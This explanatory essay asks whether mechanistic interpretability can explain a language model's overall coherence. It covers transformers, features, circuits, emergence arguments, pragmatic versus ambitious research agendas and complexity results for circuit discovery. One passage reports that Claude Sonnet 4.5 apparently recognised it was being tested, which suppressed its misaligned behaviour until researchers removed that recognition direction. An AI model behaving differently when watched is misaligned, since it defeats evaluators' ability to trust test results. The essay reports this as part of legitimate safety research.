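# Whether interpretability can explain a model's coherence as a whole, and not only its circuits and features

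## What is being asked, and the basic terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network, propose what some of them do, and change those numbers to check. They have had success explaining small pieces of large networks. They disagree about whether explaining such pieces, however many, would also explain why a whole network gives one sensible answer in what sounds like one voice.

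Suppose someone asks a language model why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the model answers: "As the days get shorter, trees stop making chlorophyll, the green pigment. The yellow pigments in the leaf, which were there all along, show through."

Researchers with access to the model's internals could hope to say quite a lot about this answer. They could look for internal activity that represents plants or colour, and for the source of the word "chlorophyll", which the user never mentioned. They could trace how the model matched the verb to the plural "pigments" rather than the singular "leaf", and so wrote "show" instead of "shows". These findings would all be about parts, and would leave out how the parts came to produce a single answer. The model combined the grammar and the botany in one sentence, and its second sentence completed the explanation begun in the first. If the next user asked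 about income tax, the model would probably explain it in the same patient manner. It isn't obvious that more findings about parts would account for this coherence.

### The parts of a transformer

The network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other assistants is a transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text.

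For each token the transformer keeps a vector, which is just a long list of activations, and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the step, which in words (and leaving out some rescaling) is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

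Because every layer does this, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. A researcher can therefore ask how much one component added to the total. But these contributions are not independent. Each component computes its own from the stream as earlier components left it, so changing an early contribution also changes many later ones.

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads that run in parallel and move information between tokens. A head turns the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at the current position. In the leaf example, a head at the position just before the verb might give most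 of its weight to "pigments" and bring over the information that the word is plural.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the neurons. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. A "component" is any of these structural parts, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

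### From neurons to features

Neurons were the obvious unit to study first, but some are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated meanings. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle shared property that would explain this and found none. Connections between such neurons are hard to interpret, because if each neuron has five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, too many to consider one by one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads are polysemantic too and that some representations seem to spread over several layers, so the units a network computes with are apparently not the neurons, heads and layers that engineers built into it.

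So researchers moved to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, a pattern across many numbers that can be present more or less strongly, and it stands for a recognisable property or concept. The exact definition is unsettled. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activity predict the presence of its concept, and that changing the activity change the related behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that don't break down into simpler independent factors. These requirements are quite different, and Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of clarity about what features are among the field's most significant open questions. This problem also affects the question of whether the parts explain the whole, since it is not fully clear what the parts are.

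Why would a network mix its concepts up across neurons in the first place? The leading hypothesis is superposition, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Bereska and Gavves set out a toy model that shows the trade. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

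h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the illustration, five features have to share two numbers. If the features are often active together, they interfere, and the model performs best by dropping some. As the features become rarer, the model fits more of them in, because they seldom interfere. But superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

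A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to undo superposition. It expands an activation vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises reconstruction errors and too much activity in the long list. Each entry corresponds to one direction, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that make it active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. By mid-2024, other groups had extracted millions from much larger models.

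Rebuilding activations from features loses information, sometimes a lot of it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so it had been using information that the rebuilt versions left out.

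### Circuits, and how researchers test them

Features and components are called a circuit once someone has worked out how they connect to carry out an identifiable task. In InceptionV1, a car detector takes input from wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. A well-known example in language models is the induction head, which works with another, earlier head. The earlier head records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head then searches for a previous position where the preceding token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the next "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely.

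Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits. A researcher can collect many prompts that exercise one ability and search for the smallest set of components that still performs it. Or they can take a single prompt and trace which features led to a particular output token.

Either way, the proposed circuit needs to be tested with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations inside the network. Ablation removes an activation, for example by setting a head's output to zero, while patching replaces it with another. In the leaf example, a researcher would run the model once on "the yellow pigments in the leaf" and once on "the yellow pigment in the leaf", then copy one head's output from the singular run into the plural one. If the model now gives "shows" a higher probability than "show", that head was carrying information about grammatical number. The usual measure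 of success is faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit reproduces what the full network does.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that activation patching gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of computation, and that its faster substitutes are more approximate. It also says that the best results come from fairly narrow tasks, such as induction and working out which of two people is the indirect object of a sentence, which are much narrower than writing a paragraph about leaves.

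### Three senses of coherence

"Coherence" can refer to at least three different things, and they need different evidence.

Coordination is coherence at a single moment. When the model produces "show", some components track grammatical number, others track the subject matter, and perhaps others track the plain tone of the explanation. They all add to the same residual stream, and the result is one suitable word.

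Continuity is the coherence of a long response. For example, a model writing a detective story might mention a missing key in the first paragraph and have the detective use it to solve the case on the last page. Each run of the network produces one token, so whatever leads the model to return to the key has to persist through thousands of runs, either in the text or in the activations at earlier positions.

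A model's character also stays consistent across conversations. A model might tactfully tell one user that a poem doesn't work, and the next day tell another user, in much the same manner, that a business plan has a flaw. The two conversations mainly share the model's weights. They have no text in common, except perhaps some standing instructions from the developer.

An answer for one of these may not apply to the others. Most methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, as Barez and colleagues note, and computations that span many tokens remain hard to identify and summarise. Those methods can therefore help explain coordination but leave continuity unexplained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, observes that explaining how a model copies a name does not automatically explain how it writes code or why it refuses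 an unsafe request. Conversely, someone might find out what gives a model its steady character without learning how its attention heads jointly select a verb.

### Two kinds of limit

If interpretability cannot yet explain coherence, the reason may be an engineering limit, which better methods, more computation or more time would remove. Barez and colleagues take roughly this view. They grant that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, that the methods scale badly, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, but they call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". In support, they list research programmes now working on the problems, which is reason for hope but doesn't show that the programmes will succeed.

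A principled limit would remain even with full access to every weight and activation. There are three quite different ways this could happen.

There may be no explanation. The arithmetic would still produce the answer, and anyone with the weights could run it again, but no account in terms of parts would do more than repeat the arithmetic. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points in this direction when it places AI models among the complex systems whose whole is more than the sum of their parts, a property philosophers call emergence.

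Or an explanation might exist that people cannot feasibly find or grasp, perhaps because the search would take too long or the result would be too big for anyone to follow. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) compares leaving interpretability to AI systems with the four colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way no human can understand. Barez and colleagues mention a related worry that some of a network's meaningful computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language.

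The remaining possibility is that several explanations fit equally well and nothing decides between them. There is some small-scale evidence of this already. The features that sparse autoencoders find are not the only way to divide up a model's activity, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a shift in circuit research from searching for one minimal circuit towards families of mechanisms that can each perform the task. The ambiguity may not be permanent, because a better method might single out one division of the network as the right one. In that case, the ambiguity would have been an engineering limit.

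### What would count as an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The first requirement is therefore that an explanation of coherence must let us predict what the model will do in cases that nobody used to construct the explanation. An explanation fitted afterwards to one good answer would not meet this requirement.

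An explanation must also correctly predict the effects of interventions on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and changing the model to see whether the predictions hold. Olah and colleagues set a similar standard in 2020, saying that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

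An explanation must also show why the model's parts fit together, which those two tests don't require. A table of several hundred components could correctly predict the model's next word and the effect of deleting any row, and so count as understanding by the definition above. But it would not explain why the grammar components and the botany components work together without spoiling each other's output, which was the original question.

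Sharkey and colleagues raise a version of this requirement when they discuss sparse autoencoders. The method treats a model's activity as a "bag of features" and doesn't describe how the features are arranged relative to one another, although their arrangement seems to reflect their meaning and function. If researchers need to know only how neighbouring features relate, it may be enough to add descriptions of those local relations to the bag. If they need to know how every feature relates to every other, the authors think current approaches may have a fundamental problem.

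### How the question entered the field

Researchers who study circuits have known from the start about the gap between explaining circuits and explaining a whole model. *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020, proposed studying neural networks the way early biologists studied cells. It made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different models. Olah and colleagues chose to study small pieces because true statements about a whole network are so hard to establish, but they acknowledged that "statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than overall model behavior". They thought that with enough effort people could break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits, but they offered this as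 a hope. They also guessed that recurring patterns among circuits, which they called motifs, might one day matter more than the individual circuits.

In a 2021 follow-up, Voss and colleagues compared work on circuits to tracing tiny veins and asked whether a network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. Olah quoted the passage two years later in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note in which he asked directly for larger-scale structure above features and circuits. One of his examples is that features often come in families, such as curve detectors that together cover every orientation. Another is that in vision models with separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, though this pattern breaks down in later layers.

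Olah also wanted the small-scale theory to be useful at the large scale, as a theory of molecules is when it predicts where the ideal gas law will fail. His best example was the induction head, which can leave a visible bump in a language model's error curve during training. Most of his other examples came from vision models. Superposition had made comparable structure much harder to find in language models, but he expected researchers to find it once superposition no longer hid it.

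## Philosophical arguments about parts and wholes

Olah hoped that better tools would reveal how the small pieces of a network fit into larger ones. Some scientists and philosophers doubt that knowing the parts could ever be enough to explain a whole, no matter how good the tools are, and their arguments usually start with physics.

### Anderson's argument from physics

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, did not dispute that everything, including our minds and bodies, obeys the same fundamental laws. He called this the reductionist hypothesis and thought that nearly all working scientists accepted it. What he rejected was something people tend to infer from it. His own argument runs roughly like this:

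1. Everything obeys a small set of fundamental laws.
2. Being able to trace things back to those laws does not imply being able to start from the laws and work out what large, complicated things will do.
3. So the sciences of large things need concepts and laws of their own. Psychology is not just applied biology, and biology is not just applied chemistry.

His worked example was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects settles into an arrangement less symmetrical than the laws it obeys. The laws of magnetism are the same in every direction, but the atoms in a bar magnet line up in one direction.

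The argument carries over to networks quite well. The transformer equations are the same for a model that writes good essays and for one with random weights, so nobody could predict the good essays from the equations alone. But interpretability researchers also have the trained weights and can watch the whole model run. Anderson was writing about predicting the large from the small, which leaves open whether someone who has seen both can explain how one produces the other. He thought physicists could, and he offered broken symmetry as the beginnings of a general theory of how differences in quantity become differences in kind. So he gives good reason to expect that an account of coherence will need concepts beyond a list of heads and features, but no reason to think that such an account is impossible.

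### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott took aim at interpretability itself in the essay that AI Frontiers published in May 2025. Their main argument goes:

1. A complex system has huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and it has properties that a handful of the same components would not have.
2. Scientists understand such systems by studying their large-scale properties. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
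3. AI models are complex systems.
4. So researchers should study AI models from the top down, and the attempt to build up an understanding from neurons and circuits is probably misguided.

The examples of weather and the heartbeat show only that an explanation can start at too low a level, which nobody disputes. Weather forecasters calculate how neighbouring parcels of air push and warm one another, and physiologists explain a heartbeat through valves, muscle and electrical signals. Both still explain the whole through its parts, at a level chosen because it worked. Features and circuits are likewise well above the level of single weights. They may still be too low, but these examples don't show that they are.

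Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely on the idea that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. *Emergence Made Ontological?*, by Philippe Huneman, lists the conditions a whole must meet to be only the sum of its parts. Its character must stay the same if someone swaps the parts around, adds or removes a few, or takes it apart and reassembles it, and the parts must neither help nor hinder one another. A transformer doesn't meet these conditions. Two attention heads in the same layer can trade places, if they take their weights with them, because the layer just adds up their outputs. But a head that moves to another layer reads a different residual stream and does something else. A bicycle doesn't meet the conditions either, and Huneman notes that almost nothing does except mass. So language models are more than the sum of their parts, but that can't be what makes them hard to explain.

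The argument about length is better. People can only work with short explanations, but a leading model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

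This seems right about a complete explanation of everything a model does, but explaining coherence is a smaller job. A short description of how a library arranges its books can explain why readers find what they want, without describing what is in the books. Similarly, there might be a short account of how a model's parts fit together, even if a list of the parts would be very long. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that short explanations tend to leave out edge cases, which is where the risks often are. A short account of why a model usually stays on topic might not help predict the one conversation in which it becomes incoherent.

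Skeptics add that the field has a poor record. In 2020, researchers tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and found that the maps barely changed when some of the model's layers were set to random values. In 2021, others found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and a different kind in another. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks it is unfair to dismiss the field as useless. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for a rival type of language model. This is a good reply, but a discovery can be useful without explaining a whole model. A poor record is also evidence only about the methods tried so far, so it may suggest that the engineering problems are severe, but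 it can't show that explaining a whole model is impossible in principle.

### Weak and strong emergence

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the properties of complex systems emergent, and philosophers use that word in two very different ways.

According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau counts a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the starting state and the rules is to simulate the system step by step. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata. The best known is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules are simple, but for many starting patterns there seems to be no way to find out what will happen except to run them.

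Strong emergence is about causes. A strongly emergent property would have effects of its own that the parts and their interactions don't account for.

Coherence in a language model is almost certainly not strongly emergent. It is a property of text, and the text comes from arithmetic that anyone with the weights can check. If coherence had effects beyond those of the arithmetic, some activation would have to differ from the value that the weights and input give it, which engineers would treat as a hardware fault.

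Weak emergence is much more plausible. There is probably no way to find out exactly what a model will write in its next five hundred words without running it or doing an equivalent amount of work. To get from there to a principled limit, though, somebody would have to argue as follows:

1. Nobody can derive a model's coherent responses except by running the model.
2. Explaining something means deriving it by a shorter route than running the system.
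3. So nobody can explain the model's coherence.

The Game of Life shows what is wrong with the first premise. One of its patterns, the glider, is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can work out where the glider will be after 400 steps without simulating them. It will be 100 cells away diagonally, if nothing gets in its way. So predicting the exact state of a crowded board may require simulation even when a more general fact about it can be predicted without running every step. Similarly, predicting the exact wording of a response may require a full run of the model, even though predicting that it will stay on topic does not.

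The second premise is too strict, because investigators explain plane crashes that nobody could have derived in advance. An account of coherence does need to make predictions to be more than an after-the-fact story, but predicting when a model will lose coherence requires much less than predicting its every word.

Philosophers also dispute whether weak emergence is a fact about systems or about the people studying them. Bedau meant it as a fact about systems. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from Wilson among others, that a definition based on what nobody can derive can only describe the limits of our knowledge. If the objection is right, calling coherence weakly emergent doesn't tell us much about the model.

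Anyone who argues that interpretability cannot explain coherence even in principle needs a claim stronger than weak emergence but weaker than strong emergence. They must claim that every description of coherence more general than the model's arithmetic, at any level, is inaccurate. Induction heads are a counterexample for one small behaviour, but for coherence as a whole the claim is neither proven nor refuted.

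### Organisation belongs to the explanation

The standard reply to these arguments comes from philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience, among them Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on this work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities "organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon". A heap of bicycle parts doesn't explain how a bicycle works, because the arrangement of the parts is missing. If organisation is part of a mechanistic explanation, then a catalogue of features and circuits is an incomplete one, and its failure to explain coherence is not evidence against mechanistic explanation.

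Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while another may explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers are free to look for mechanisms at a high level, and so can dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism.

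The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and they infer that we learn far more from how components are organised than from studying them in isolation. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Craver or Bechtel could agree with nearly all of this.

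On this reply, researchers should describe the organisation, but a given network may not have one that anyone can describe. Bechtel and Richardson treated taking a system apart as a research strategy that works badly when the parts affect each other too much. The parts of a language model might affect each other that much.

### Coordinated discovery

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook, two philosophers at Bayreuth, propose a way to explain an AI system as a whole. They object to what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, where researchers develop a separate method for each situation. One method, LIME, builds a simple stand-in model to show which features of an input counted most towards one classification. Another shows, for example, a person who was refused a loan what would have had to be different for the algorithm to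 approve it. Each can be useful, but Kästner and Crook argue that no number of such explanations adds up to an understanding of how the system works as a whole.

One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. The researchers then studied CLIP's neurons and found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the mistake easy to explain and helps people predict similar ones.

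Kästner and Crook recommend combining methods from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks what a system does into smaller tasks. Localisation assigns each task to a part. Recomposition rebuilds the system to check that the parts do the job together. They illustrate this with Olah and colleagues' work on curve detection in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but Olah's team could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences. A team member then followed that description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

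Recomposition is the step that bears most on coherence, because it tests whether researchers know how the parts fit together and not only what they are. Kästner and Crook want to know how a system works as a whole, but their best example is a curve detector, which is only a small part of a system. Their objection to divide-and-conquer methods also applies to the field they recommend instead, because researchers who explain separate circuits for separate tasks may also end up with unconnected explanations.

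Defenders of interpretability have replies to people who think the project is hopeless. Networks reuse the same patterns many times, so there is less to learn than the number of parameters suggests. If scientists lack the right concepts, they can invent them, as they have before. Nobody has fully explained the brain, but networks are much easier to study because a researcher can read every weight and perform any experiment. Kästner and Crook also expect that findings about one language model will often carry over to others. These reasons to expect progress apply to coherence too, provided that it depends on recurring patterns and not on thousands of unrelated adjustments.

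### More than one way to divide a network

To describe how a network is organised, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Interpretability researchers often write as if each network had one correct set of parts that a good enough method would find. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition and see little reason to believe it. Sparse autoencoders produce more and finer features when researchers choose different settings, and there is no principled way to decide between the results. That looks like a failure if one set of features must be the true one, but biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the right way to divide up life.

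On this pluralist view, a good decomposition is one that helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene for a particular purpose. The best division for detecting deception may not be the best for explaining why a detective story stays consistent with its clues. The worry that several explanations might fit equally well has some mathematical support, but pluralism makes it much less serious, because explanations that answer different questions don't compete. Pluralism doesn't help, however, when two explanations answer the same question, such as what keeps a particular response on topic. Researchers can test them by running an intervention for which they predict different results, but if they agree about every intervention, this can't settle which is right.

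Williams and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the word "feature", which researchers apply both to a direction inside the network and to what the direction represents. They call the direction the vehicle and what it represents the content. When a model writes that yellow pigments were in the leaf all along, the sentence fits the one before it because of what the two sentences mean, but the network multiplies and adds vehicles. An explanation of coherence therefore has to show why operations on vehicles so reliably conform to the relations between their contents, which a list pairing each vehicle with its content doesn't do.

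Scientists usually begin by describing what they want to explain, including the odd cases and the ways it breaks down. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers neglect this behavioural work and suggest doing more of it. For coherence, that would mean finding out exactly when models contradict themselves or drop a plan before looking inside them to see why.

### A missing level of description

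Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, thinks the main thing lacking is theory. He starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. With language models, the problem is predicting the next token and the machinery is hardware that multiplies matrices, but nobody can yet properly describe the procedure.

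Kelly argues that current descriptions of language models each leave something out. Engineers describe a model as a sequence predictor, which is accurate about its training but omits the structure that training produced. He compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water. Interpretability researchers describe a collection of circuits, but Kelly objects that a full catalogue of circuits is no more a theory of the model than a parts list is a theory of an engine. Cognitive scientists describe a system that represents and reasons, but they give no mechanism, so they struggle to explain why performance drops when the surface details of a familiar problem change.

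Kelly asks for a "composition principle", an account of when local mechanisms combine to produce coherent behaviour and when they fail to. This is a useful statement of what is missing, especially the part about failure. His own proposal is less convincing. He suggests that language models are systems for "representational compression", which store the structure of the knowledge in their training text, and that their parts combine through the interaction of these compressed representations in the residual stream. He admits that this is only a beginning, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would show whether he is right.

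Kelly says the gap exists because engineers train language models instead of designing them, so nobody specified their internal organisation. He calls this a structural problem, not a temporary lack of knowledge. But nobody specified the organisation of the heart either, and physiologists explain it well. Kelly also thinks interpretability has now made the missing theory possible, so he is not really describing a limit in principle.

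### Where is the university?

Everyone discussed so far treats coherence as something that still needs explaining once the parts are known. An example in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) casts some doubt on this. A visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor imagines that the university is one more building, when it is the way that everything they have seen is organised. Ryle called the visitor's error a category mistake.

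Someone who understood all of a model's circuits and how they worked together would be making the same mistake if they then asked where the coherence was. We need not suppose that a network contains an extra ingredient that combines grammar and botany into a single answer.

Ryle's example still leaves interpretability researchers with something to explain. The visitor has seen only the buildings and doesn't know that the colleges admit the students while the university sets the examinations and awards the degrees. Without knowing this, they don't understand the university, and they'd be right to keep asking questions, though "where is it?" is the wrong one. Researchers with a catalogue of circuits are in about the same position.

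The example also cannot show that coherence has no location. A university has central offices, and closing one would disrupt the whole university. A network might have a comparable part, such as a small group of directions that strongly affects its character in every conversation. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

### The trouble with a single unifying part

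If researchers found a component that seemed to make everything else in the network work together, it could be a real discovery, but it couldn't be the whole explanation, because the component would have parts of its own. Even a single attention head carries out several steps that have to fit together. If parts can only work together when something else unifies them, then the component's parts need a unifier too, and so do the parts of that unifier, without end. If the component's parts instead fit together through their own organisation, then parts can sometimes work together without a unifier, and the rest of the network might do the same.

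The regress is a good argument against ending an explanation with a unifying part, but it doesn't show that no such part exists. A conductor helps an orchestra play together without needing a second conductor inside their head. The unifying part should, however, be simpler to explain than the coherence it is supposed to produce.

Every run of a transformer ends with the choice of a single token, which forces a kind of unity on the output. But a network with random weights also chooses a single token each run and writes gibberish, so this choice doesn't ensure that the text makes sense.

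### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers have to decide what to work on while philosophers still disagree. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete test task.

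One of their examples comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's internals.

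Nanda and colleagues give practical reasons for the change. Rebuilding activations from features introduces an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes the results of the experiment harder to interpret. Models now also work through long exchanges and use outside tools, so the computation to be explained is much more complicated. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". But Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that ambitious goals would succeed with more time and investment, so they are describing a severe engineering limit.

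Their most relevant point about coherence is in a footnote. They suspect that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the tail. If that's right, how well it can explain coherence depends largely on which part coherence comes from. A few legible mechanisms might keep a response on topic, in which case researchers could explain its continuity without explaining the heuristics. Or the parts might fit together only because thousands of small heuristics resolve the conflicts between them.

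Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was giving his personal opinion, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of printing out a few values and guessing. A programmer who switches to a debugger often finds many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, which leaves plenty of room to improve. He hopes researchers can first produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, then use what they learn to attempt GPT-2. He admits that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible".

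One commenter argued that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could overturn the answer. This objection is especially serious for claims about coherence, because saying that a model's parts don't interfere with one another is a claim about all of them.

The pragmatic programme also has critics. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that researchers who choose projects by their expected impact will miss discoveries that come from open-ended curiosity. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh calls the programme "quietly broken". Yogesh argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. That is a fair warning for anyone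 interested in coherence, because the Sonnet 4.5 result was valuable for safety, but we learned almost nothing from it about how the model's parts fit together.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers could find a mechanistic explanation for every small region of the relevant data even if no single explanation worked for all the regions. The commenter was approaching the problem with sheaves, which mathematicians use to study when local information fits together into something global.

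## Proofs about what decomposition can deliver

Nobody has proved that a network's coherence can be explained through its parts, or that it can't. Existing proofs cover narrower questions, such as how much work it takes to find a circuit, or whether only one explanation will fit a given network. These results are easy to overinterpret because each depends on assumptions, and the accompanying experiments mostly use networks far simpler than a modern language model.

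### The cost of finding a circuit

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 144 attention heads. A circuit can include or leave out each head, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all.

The number of possible sets of heads doesn't by itself make circuits hard to find. There are far more ways to order 144 names, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly using a method that skips nearly all the orders. The difficulty depends on whether there is a similar shortcut for circuit discovery.

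Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs. They used the standard from complexity theory, which counts a problem as tractable if some method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

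It is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the full network on one input. The circuit has to be sufficient, which Barez and colleagues define as producing the behaviour when nothing else is active. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for every input is harder still, because checking even one candidate may require ruling out failures across all possible inputs. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose ablation would change the output, or a small set to patch.

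Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of the queries remain intractable even if researchers accept an approximate answer or consider only networks and circuits that are small in some respect, such as the number of layers.

Some more modest queries are tractable. One is to find every neuron that is active for all the inputs in one list and for none in another. Another is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit with at least one necessary component. Suppose a researcher puts the 144 heads in order and removes them one at a time. The network gives its usual output with every head present but not with all of them removed, so at some point removing a single head must change the output. The heads that remained just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. By testing the middle of the order, then the middle of whichever half must contain such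 a point, and so on, the researcher can find one in about eight tests. But most of the other heads in the circuit could still be unnecessary.

The hardness results are about the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks built to hide their circuits. Trained networks may be much easier. Assigning airline crews to flights is NP-hard in general, but airlines do it every day because they rarely face the worst cases and can accept a good answer that isn't the best one. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard their queries are for trained networks, but they show that researchers can convert some of the hard ones into problems that already have good heuristics. Work on automated discovery with provable guarantees continues, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

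The results also matter less for coherence than they might seem to, because many of the hard queries are about finding a small circuit. An account of how a model's parts work together doesn't have to identify the smallest set of parts that would suffice.

### One network, thousands of explanations

A successful search may find only one of many circuits that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and count how many fit.

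Méloux and colleagues studied a network that had learned a simple function, XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. They found 85 different circuits in the network that each computed XOR correctly. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways, which makes 45,543 explanations of the same network.

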